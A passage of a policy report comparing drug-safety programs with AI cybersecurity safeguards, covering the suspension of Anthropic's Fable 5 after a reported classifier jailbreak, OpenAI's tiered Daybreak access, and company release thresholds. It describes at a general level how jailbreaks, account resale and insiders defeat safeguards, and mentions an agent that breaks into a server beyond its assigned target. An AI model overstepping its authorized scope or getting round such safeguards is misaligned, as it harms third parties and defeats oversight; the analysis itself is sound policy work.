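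Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Without published criteria, outsiders could not check whether the government would have treated another company the same way.

The suspension has also made the voluntary framework look less voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned developers who do not use the order's process that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models, and said that they now know it. Later in June, OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). But the threat of a shutdown may make developers less willing to tell the government about weaknesses.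 The Atlantic Council therefore argues that the thresholds for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

### No threshold and no partial withdrawal

Anthropic and Commerce had not agreed in advance on what kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find jailbreaks, and it considered a narrow one a reason to improve a classifier. Officials considered Amazon's report a reason to take the model down, and Commerce acted within about a day of Jassy's warning. The FDA, which also had no threshold for unsafe fentanyl prescriptions, spent years asking for more data. An agreed threshold could have prompted the FDA to act sooner, and it could have settled whether one narrow jailbreak was enough to withdraw Fable 5.

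They also had no plan for withdrawing only part of the service. Lawyers, analysts and most programmers lost access to Fable 5 because of a problem with its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions going to Opus 4.8, and it could have tried the same with cybersecurity questions while it studied Amazon's report. Officials might still have objected, because prompts that disguise security work as ordinary programming could also get past a broad block. And because Commerce's order restricted whole models and divided users by nationality, Anthropic could not have complied by turning off only the cybersecurity functions.

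## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI has mostly worked in the opposite order from Anthropic. It released models with strong cybersecurity skills to all its customers, with safeguards that blocked risky requests. It then loosened those safeguards for users who verified their identity, an arrangement called trusted access. OpenAI launched its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, on February 5, 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

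### From a pilot to GPT-6 Cyber

The pilot accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers to detect suspicious activity. But earlier restrictions had also hindered legitimate work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can serve either defense or attack. Under the pilot, users could verify their identity to avoid some blocks, and security teams could ask to join an invitation-only tier with more permissive models.

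On April 14 OpenAI said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyze a compiled program without its source code. The plan was much less restrictive than Anthropic's plan for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

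OpenAI has since released several more cyber models, and in August it divided the program, now called Daybreak, into a Blue tier and a more permissive Red tier.

| Date (2026) | Most permissive model | Who could use that model | Numbers OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Not named | Invited researchers and teams | None |
| April 14 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies, organizations and researchers | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams, for the whole program |
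| May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview | None |
| August 10 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved Red users | None |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber | A few approved Red customers, with all Red customers to follow | None |

The April numbers described a planned expansion. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people and teams have actually joined.

The early cyber models differed from the public ones mainly in which requests they refused. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. The later models are also more skilled. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, on most cyber tasks. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities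 in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model.

OpenAI now gives its most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of vetted customers first, which brings its approach closer to Anthropic's. It initially released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). But in September it released Astra broadly, even though Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

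### One vulnerability at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels differ when a user asks for a program that demonstrates how to exploit a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, or the system flags the chat, but the model can offer to help find and update vulnerable software. For a user with trusted access, GPT-5.5 builds a vulnerable test server and writes an exploit for it.

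The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses this even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack and breaks into a test service. The published request includes no evidence that the user owns the website or has permission to attack it. At this level of access, OpenAI depends on vetting users, agreeing on permitted uses and monitoring for misuse.

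OpenAI later measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The results are in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 percent |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3 percent |
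| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 percent |

Blue access made almost no difference on this test. OpenAI said Blue removed the separate system that screens requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model had also learned to refuse, and it still did. Blue is meant for more routine work, such as reviewing code or analyzing malware, which the test did not cover.

The limits have also changed. In May OpenAI listed credential theft among the activities that trusted access would still block. In August it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber helping with a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Professional testers use such tools, but a thief can use stolen cookies to get into someone's accounts.

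### What users must prove

By November the program had these levels, according to OpenAI:

| Level | What the user must show | What becomes easier | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | Nothing about security work | Code review, patching, planning defenses | Risky dual-use requests; all cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Identity or business verification; a defensive purpose | Analyzing malware, investigating incidents, checking patches | All cyber models; the newest general models keep their ordinary safeguards |
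| Daybreak Red | Separate approval as an organization, with stronger checks | Penetration testing, writing exploits, simulated attacks | GPT-6 Cyber, without further approval; unauthorized targets |

An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. The applicant must also register a physical security key, a small device that confirms each login. The applicant can no longer log in with passwords or codes sent by text message, which criminals can trick people into revealing. OpenAI then reviews the application and can still reject it.

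An organization fills in a form and verifies its business through Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI then does its own checks. For Red, employees must log in through the organization's central system, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. After approval, the looser safeguards don't apply until an administrator turns them on for particular employees or projects.

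Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test. They cannot share or resell their access, or build it into a product for customers. Security companies that want to do so can apply to a separate partner program.

Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. In April, OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that these customers might face limits on the more permissive models. It was especially concerned about access through other companies' platforms, where it might not know who the user was or what the work was for.

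Customers approved for Daybreak must arrange zero data retention separately. To use GPT-6 Cyber through the API without retention, they generally also need Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse without letting OpenAI staff read the content. This condition is stricter than the one Anthropic set for some vetted Mythos 5.2 customers, but if the system misses an attack, there could likewise be no conversations to examine.

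### The argument for verifying users

OpenAI argues that risk depends not only on a model's abilities but also on who is using it, for what purpose and with how much access. If OpenAI blocked every request for an exploit, it would stop legitimate testers, while criminals could turn to other models, including open-weight ones.

The company also says that access should depend on clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it wants to automate over time. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, an implicit contrast with Anthropic's consortium.

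Broad access is most useful if it helps defenders more than attackers. In June, OpenAI said its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. It designed its safeguards to make large-scale misuse harder while still permitting everyday security work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, calls this period a "defender's window" that will close as hacking abilities spread.

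The evidence from GPT-5.6 may not apply to later models. GPT-6 Cyber's Linux exploits suggest the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them is shrinking, although researchers wrote those exploits with a restricted model and did not use them in real attacks. OpenAI seems to recognize the greater risk, since it gives Blue users looser safeguards on older models and some less capable GPT-6 models, but not on Astra.

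OpenAI is right that the user matters, but an identity check does not show what the user intends to do or whether a network's owner has agreed to a test. Certifying doctors to prescribe fentanyl had a similar limit, since it did not ensure that their patients were opioid-tolerant. To check permission, OpenAI would need something like a signed agreement from each target's owner, which would be slow to collect and hard to automate.

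The criteria also become less objective at the higher tiers. Anyone can check whether an applicant has a security key or is over 18, but OpenAI also considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Assessing that requires judgment and probably favors established companies. OpenAI has not published a test for deciding which Red customers get GPT-6 Cyber first.

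### Stolen accounts, resale and insiders

The security keys protect well against stolen passwords, because a criminal who tricks an employee into typing a password on a fake website still can't log in. In June, OpenAI began requiring stronger logins for individuals with the most permissive models, and existing individual users had until October 1 to register a physical key. A key does not help if malware controls a computer on which the user has already logged in. Software that connects through the API uses a secret code instead of a physical key, and a thief could copy that code. The list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber would block many attempts to use a copied code.

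Resale is harder to prevent because the account's owner cooperates. Someone could pass verification, log in with a real security key and forward other people's requests to the model. OpenAI forbids this and could look for unusual patterns of use, but the identity check would not detect it.

People seem to resell and share ordinary OpenAI accounts. In early November users reported a wave of account closures, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes as unverified. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, says many of the accounts had resold API credits, shared team memberships or used software that turned a subscription into a service for others. Some users said they had done none of this. OpenAI had not publicly explained the closures when the article appeared. The reports do not show whether anyone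 resold Daybreak access.

An insider, such as an engineer at a respected security company, might use Red access to attack a former employer. The engineer would pass every check, and GPT-5.6-Cyber would refuse few of the requests. Verification might still deter the engineer, because OpenAI and the company would know whose account it was. It would also help investigators if someone noticed the attack and had kept enough records. The company can reduce the danger by giving Red access only to employees who need it and having a second person review risky work.

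Verifying the user also does not control what the model does during a task. OpenAI warns that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment". An honest tester could ask an AI agent to examine one server and find that it had broken into another. OpenAI recommends running such work in isolated environments, and says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that researchers set.

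### Defenders who are left out

OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. An individual who fails verification may get another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Secrecy makes the checks harder for criminals to defeat, but it also prevents an honest applicant from correcting a mistake. At least once, OpenAI removed Blue access from an undisclosed number of individuals because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologized and told them to apply again, but did not guarantee approval.

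Independent researchers cannot apply for Red. In August OpenAI had described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but by November only organizations could apply, although a few individuals had access as exceptions. A freelancer who finds flaws in open-source software can therefore use Blue but may not be able to get help proving that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI's rules for organizations exclude services sold to outside clients, so a five-person security firm that tests other companies' networks would apparently have to join the partner program.

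Small organizations can also benefit from that program indirectly. A hospital without security researchers could hire a partner, such as IBM or CrowdStrike, to find flaws in its systems using OpenAI's models. The partner keeps control of the model, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), so OpenAI does not have to vet the hospital. This arrangement resembles Anthropic's output-only access, but it works only for defenders who can find and afford a partner.

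In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for organizations that protect essential services. Mboizi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* that OpenAI wanted customers to use the support within six months and gave priority to defenders with few resources. The money can help a small water company that cannot afford the models, but not a researcher in a country where Daybreak is unavailable.

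OpenAI has also made agreements with foreign governments. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. The list, from June, includes no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

Defenders who fail verification can still use OpenAI's general models with ordinary safeguards, where those models are available. They can ask Astra to review code and write patches, but will get much less help with exploits. This access is the main advantage of releasing broadly first, compared with a closed program like the one for Mythos Preview.

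### The missing figures

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many applications it has approved or denied, how often it blocks legitimate work at each tier, how many verified users have misused the models, or how many have lost access for doing so. The 95 percent completion rate means that GPT-5.6-Cyber rarely refuses risky requests, but it does not measure how many of the people making them are defenders.

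An approval rate alone would not be enough either. Suppose 10,000 defenders and 100 attackers apply, and OpenAI approves 95 percent of the defenders and 5 percent of the attackers. It would turn away 500 defenders and admit five attackers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the five attackers could do before OpenAI stopped them, and how much the 500 defenders needed the models.

To judge the program, outsiders would need at least these figures:

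- applications, approvals, denials and waiting times for each tier, by country and size of organization
- legitimate requests that the safeguards still block, per active user
- confirmed cases of misuse, separated into stolen accounts, resold access and insiders, with the time OpenAI took to detect each one
- revoked accounts by reason, including how many OpenAI later restored
- vulnerabilities that participants actually repaired, compared with the number they found

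The fourth item matters because OpenAI can revoke access by mistake. 机器之心 describes a security researcher whose account OpenAI closed for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher did reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologized. Counting closed accounts without also counting reversals would make this case look like a success.

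OpenAI can report only the misuse it detects, so its count of confirmed misuse will always be too low. It could learn more by paying outside testers to apply with false identities, buy access from verified users and simulate an insider attack. The share of testers who succeeded would give a direct but rough estimate of how often real attackers could do the same.

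## Where drug evidence applies to AI and where it does not

Drug programs and AI safeguards are both meant to keep a useful product available while stopping its most dangerous uses. The seven cases differ in who gets hurt, who can stop a dangerous use, and whether anyone can count the harm.

| Case | Who bears the harm | Do users try to evade the safeguard? | Can anyone count the harm? | Who can block use | Main burden | What changed the rules |
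|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin | The fetus | Some patients fake home tests | Partly; many pregnancy records are incomplete | The central system and pharmacists | Denials and delayed treatment | The pandemic, then a review after the 2021 system failure |
| Clozapine | The patient | Little sign of it, but many tests are missed | Neutropenia yes, from medical records | Pharmacists, until November 2021 | Interrupted treatment | System failures, then FDA studies |
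| Transmucosal fentanyl | Mainly the patient | Some doctors ignored the rules; Insys misled insurers | Unsafe prescriptions yes; deaths due to the drugs no | The database and pharmacists, but nobody had to verify tolerance until 2021 | Paperwork and perhaps lost access | Prescription records pointing to unsafe use |
| Rescheduled drugs and prescriber rules | Users, and others who take their drugs | Some people buy from illegal sellers | Overdose deaths yes; their causes often not | Pharmacists and clinics | Extra appointments, daily clinic visits | Data on abuse, the pandemic, acts of Congress |
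| Fable 5's general release | Mostly strangers | Attackers do | Blocked requests yes; harm mostly not | Anthropic's classifiers | Weaker answers to harmless requests | Retrained classifiers and new models |
| Fable 5's suspension | Mostly strangers | Amazon's researchers found a way; criminals could too | No public count | The Commerce Department | All customers lost the model for over two weeks | One reported bypass, then a new classifier |
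| Trusted Access for Cyber | Mostly strangers | Thieves, resellers and insiders could | OpenAI has published no count | OpenAI | Identity checks and excluded researchers | More capable models |

### Patterns across the cases

Checks that could block a prescription changed behavior more than signatures did. Requiring authorization numbers for isotretinoin enforced pregnancy testing better than doctors' stickers had, while much unsafe fentanyl use continued even though prescribers signed statements. OpenAI's rule that users may attack only systems they have permission to test similarly relies on users' promises, whereas Fable 5's classifier can block the request.

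However, a block stops only the problems it checks for. Clozapine's shared program did not block patients whose last blood test was months old. Better compliance also may not reduce the harm, and it is still unknown whether iPLEDGE prevented pregnancies during treatment.

Every safeguard caused problems, many of them for people who posed little danger. Isotretinoin's system issued millions of denials, including many to people who could not become pregnant. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions on Fable 5, then narrowed the block two months later.

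Switching computer systems caused some of the worst disruptions, for clozapine in 2015 and 2021 and for isotretinoin in 2021. OpenAI had a smaller failure of this kind when a verification error removed some users' access. A developer should decide beforehand what happens if its verification system breaks. The FDA suspended clozapine's checks because going without the drug was also dangerous. For a model that writes exploits, however, the safer default may be to send users to an older model until verification works again.

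Regulators often revised drug controls late. The stricter fentanyl rules took effect more than five years after the manufacturers reported widespread unsafe use, and the FDA approved the latest changes to isotretinoin's controls more than two years after ordering them. Commerce was an exception, acting quickly against Fable 5.

### Patients and attackers

Most isotretinoin patients want to avoid the harm the program exists to prevent, so the program mainly has to deal with forgotten tests, failed contraception and carelessness. By contrast, a criminal using an AI model wants to break into a network and will rephrase the request after each refusal.

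Transmucosal fentanyl is the closest drug case on this point, because Insys undermined a program it was helping to run. A verified user who resells access to a cyber model would have a similar motive to defeat the rules from inside. But Insys wanted sales and was willing to risk the deaths that followed. None of the drug cases involves people who set out to injure strangers.

Attackers can also share what they learn. A patient who fakes a pregnancy test gets capsules only for herself, but someone who publishes a universal jailbreak lets other attackers use it too. iPLEDGE's low rate of unauthorized dispensing is therefore poor evidence of how often attackers would get past a classifier.

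### Molecules and models

A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so researchers can keep adding to the evidence about it. In 2024 the FDA could judge clozapine partly on data from patients who had started taking it in 1999. By contrast, Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5 after 12 weeks and a second successor 10 weeks after that, with changes to both the model and its safeguards.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that regulators can combine thousands of patients' experiences only if the patients used a comparable product. But companies can train an AI model further or connect it to new tools after its release, and either step may alter its risks. Regulators would then have to decide whether the altered model is a new product and whether the old evidence still applies.

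Restricting a product can also send users to its rivals. Hydrocodone is the best drug comparison, because moving it to a stricter schedule shifted some demand to other opioids and probably to illegal sellers. But a new rival AI model can appear within weeks, so a developer may have to reassess the alternatives more often than drug officials do.

Dronabinol also resembles Fable 5 in that its schedule depends on the form of the product, just as the rules for Anthropic's model depend on whether the customer gets Fable or Mythos. However, the capsule's slow onset is a physical property, whereas a jailbreak can defeat the classifiers that separate Fable from Mythos.

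### Many patients and one disaster

Drugs usually harm patients one at a time. If a drug damages livers, doctors see the first cases and can warn others before thousands more people take it. By contrast, one AI-written attack program could hit many hospitals in a night, and an engineered pathogen could spread from person to person. Methadone is the closest drug comparison because a take-home dose can kill a child who finds it, but one dose rarely harms more than one person.

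The lack of past disasters is therefore weaker reassurance for AI than for a drug. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug regulators know where to look for most of the danger. Regulators can measure liver damage, estimate how often it occurs and predict what follows. Experts can name some possible AI disasters but cannot give reliable probabilities for them, and there may be others nobody has imagined.

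Testing has the same limitation. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to break AI safeguards with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A tester who tries every known kind of jailbreak could similarly miss an unknown kind that gets past the safeguards.

Some lessons from drug monitoring still apply to AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI models in use, notes that most reported drug side effects are minor but a few are severe and need a rapid response. AI monitors also have to find a few dangerous events among many trivial ones. The comparison works better for ordinary cybercrime, which has many separate victims, than for biological weapons, where the first successful attack could be the catastrophe.

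### Recalls, copies and leaks

A manufacturer can recall pills that patients have not taken. Hosted AI is easier to withdraw, as the same-day shutdown of Fable 5 showed, but users keep any exploits they have saved.

Published weights are more like cannabis than a prescription drug. People can grow new cannabis plants from the ones they have, and millions of Americans used the drug despite its decades in Schedule I. Copying a model is even easier, although running a large one requires expensive computers.

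Even an unreleased model can be dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf and few people would steal it, whereas a thief could copy a model's weights and use them. Controls on dispensing drugs do not prevent theft from a laboratory. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need regulatory approval for some steps before release, such as a very large training run.

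### Logs, fast repairs and better experiments

AI providers have some advantages over the FDA. A company that hosts its model can record every request and answer in one place. The FDA had to piece together its evidence on clozapine from several incomplete sources.

Providers can also change a safeguard for all customers at once. Anthropic revised its classifier for AI research two days after Fable 5's launch and trained a new cybersecurity classifier in less than three weeks. When drug manufacturers change a safeguard, they have to retrain doctors and pharmacists and sometimes print new labels.

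Testers can attack an AI safeguard without hurting anyone, but researchers could not ethically test iPLEDGE by trying to get isotretinoin to pregnant women. An AI provider could also run a controlled experiment by using a new classifier for a random half of its customers and comparing how many harmless requests the old and new classifiers blocked. Studies of iPLEDGE had no such control group.

These advantages depend on the provider keeping and reviewing records, so they shrink under no-retention agreements and disappear with open weights. Logs also don't show what a user did with an answer, and a company whose files were stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI model. Public databases of AI incidents could fill some gaps, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the databases do not work together.

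### The case for and against an FDA for AI

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean approval before release. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test a product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next step. The company has a strong reason to test carefully because poor evidence could keep its product off the market. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a successful company wants a good reputation with the officials who will judge its next drug.

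Most of the evidence in the drug cases comes from after approval, when the FDA has less control. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Weak enforcement of the fentanyl program therefore does not show that a regulator would be equally weak before release.

Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless consider drug-style approval a poor fit for the most advanced AI, mainly because officials would struggle to enforce the rules and AI tests cannot yet measure catastrophic risk the way clinical trials measure side effects. Regulators might not know about every model or test, and a developer in another country could avoid the rules. But training a leading model takes so much computing power that regulators might be able to detect it through data centers, and only a few companies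 may be able to afford it.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. The 1906 drug law let the US government inspect and remove products but did not require approval before sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that approval became mandatory only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. The thalidomide disaster then led to a requirement that companies prove their drugs work. Drug regulators took decades to learn how to judge drugs, and AI regulators might also learn from lighter rules first. Carpenter and Ezell recognize that this approach is dangerous because there may be no good way to recover from a sufficiently severe AI disaster.

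The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, is more willing to start by requiring approval. Its report *Safe before sale* (2023) uses interviews with 20 experts to compare general-purpose AI models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. It recommends that developers prove a model is safe before selling it, and that regulators have direct access to the evidence. Developers and hosting companies would also have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that caused harm.

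The institute acknowledges that the FDA mostly assesses products for narrow uses and could miss a general model's unexpected abilities. It proposes developing new tests and monitoring models more closely after release. It also suggests lighter requirements and support for small companies, since costly approval could favor the largest ones.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that FDA-style approval fits a particular AI application better than the general model it is built on. Officials can ask whether a tool for reading X-rays is safe and effective, but they cannot list in advance every harm a general model might cause.

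That objection is weaker when officials are deciding whether to release a single dangerous capability. They can decide whether to give everyone a model that can write exploits without foreseeing all of its uses. They need to know how much it helps attackers with the safeguards on, how easily people can defeat those safeguards, and what legitimate users would gain. These questions are still difficult, but testers can work on them.

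AI Now also thinks regulators should demand evidence of benefits as well as safety. It considers approval before sale the strongest point of control, partly because the FDA has less power once a product is on the market. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds the same weakness in the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices, where the agency relies heavily after approval on manufacturers' own reports.

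According to AI Now, doctors and insurers provide another check on drugs because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for one that the FDA has approved. AI has few equivalents. Anyone with an ordinary Fable 5 account can send it a request without a professional deciding whether the answer is appropriate. But the fentanyl case shows the risk of relying too much on professionals, since some of them took Insys's money.

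### Fears of delay

US officials seriously considered FDA-style approval for AI models in 2026. In May, *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discussed reports that the White House might vet models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said developers might have to prove models safe "just like an FDA drug". But in July an outgoing White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026). *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was calling for FDA-style approval in October.

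The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that slow approval can kill people. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays for this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It also notes that a drug can take 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while an AI model may be current for only 10 to 15 months, so a model could be outdated before a long review ends. It favors voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for cyber defenders.

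Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits and that officials often lack the information to make good decisions, but he still wants mandatory testing. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes limiting it to models above a certain computing threshold and to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. These limits would exclude most AI products, but the essay's concern about time would still apply to the most useful models.

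The harm from delay also depends on what people can use in the meantime. Customers waiting for a new model can often keep using the previous one, so they miss only the new model's improvements. Developers can also release part of a model's abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. These options make a short review less harmful than the propranolol comparison suggests, though a hospital that needs the new model to find a flaw in its network could still suffer serious harm.

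### Fears of political control

Other critics worry that a president would use approval to reward friends and punish enemies. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that since a Supreme Court decision in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, and that a new AI regulator would too. Gadinis, a law professor, proposes a written standard and independent auditors who check whether developers follow it.

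His model is the international board that writes accounting standards. It began as an industry club, but in 2001 its members became full-time and gave up their positions with the firms. Securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over its rules. This structure could protect AI standards from both politicians and developers. It could not stop a release by itself, because someone would need the legal power to act on a bad audit.

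The power to block a release is the main difference between the two leading companies' proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government would have this power under Anthropic's plan, but OpenAI's evaluator would not. Amodei says a plan like Anthropic's must include protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Another option is a regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises US stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that the industry and the administration might agree on one. Gadinis objects that the Treasury's version would still report to an official whom the president can fire.

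The Cato Institute considered the process behind Fable 5's suspension worse in some ways than formal approval. It notes that the FDA must at least tie its decisions to specific risks, and it wants Congress to set similar limits on the government's power over AI.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another bill, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*).

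Court review would make officials explain their decisions, which Commerce did not have to do publicly in June. But a lawsuit could take longer than a model's useful life, and a developer might win its case after customers had moved to a rival. The right to sue would protect developers much better if a judge could also decide quickly whether the block stays in force during the case.

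## Criteria for general release

US developers do not need government approval before releasing a model, so they mostly decide for themselves, using their own rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published such rules. The companies describe in some detail the dangerous abilities that call for stronger safeguards, but they give few numbers for how well the safeguards must work before everyone can use the model.

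### Company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it can automate either attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it can, without human guidance, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal.

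OpenAI can release a model it rates High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal committee judges whether the safeguards meet this standard, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. The committee can consider evidence that criminals cannot get harmful help from the model, that OpenAI would catch them in time, or that the people with access will not misuse it. Staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and what mark it must reach, but OpenAI's framework does not list the marks.

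OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It requires staff to record why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. It also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' rules in July 2026. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had postponed the question, and the February 2026 version dropped cyber as a category. For chemical and biological weapons, the April version calls for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the chance that individuals or small teams will cause a catastrophe. The policy does not specify the tests in advance, so Anthropic decides for each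 model what counts as enough evidence.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses expected harm as a criterion. A model reaches the framework's cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm "at severe scale", but the threshold includes no number for "severe".

| Company | What triggers stronger controls on cyber capability | What permits release |
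|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model can automate certain attacks (High or Critical) | An internal decision that safeguards sufficiently minimize severe harm |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold as of July 2026 | The company's judgment that its safeguards are robust enough |
| Google DeepMind | The model adds expected harm at severe scale | Internal approval of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |

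A developer with a formal threshold can still allow wider access than one without. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both appeared in April 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and released it. Anthropic had no threshold for Mythos Preview but gave it only to vetted organizations. Anthropic's choice was more cautious, but outsiders could not look up what evidence would end the restriction.

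### OpenAI's first Critical model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after a security incident, and it kept its largest planned run on hold.

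OpenAI set out new requirements on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Researchers must isolate risky work more strictly and show stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training. Automated monitors check for unauthorized actions, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

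OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported the next day that the new version was still in preparation. In late September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

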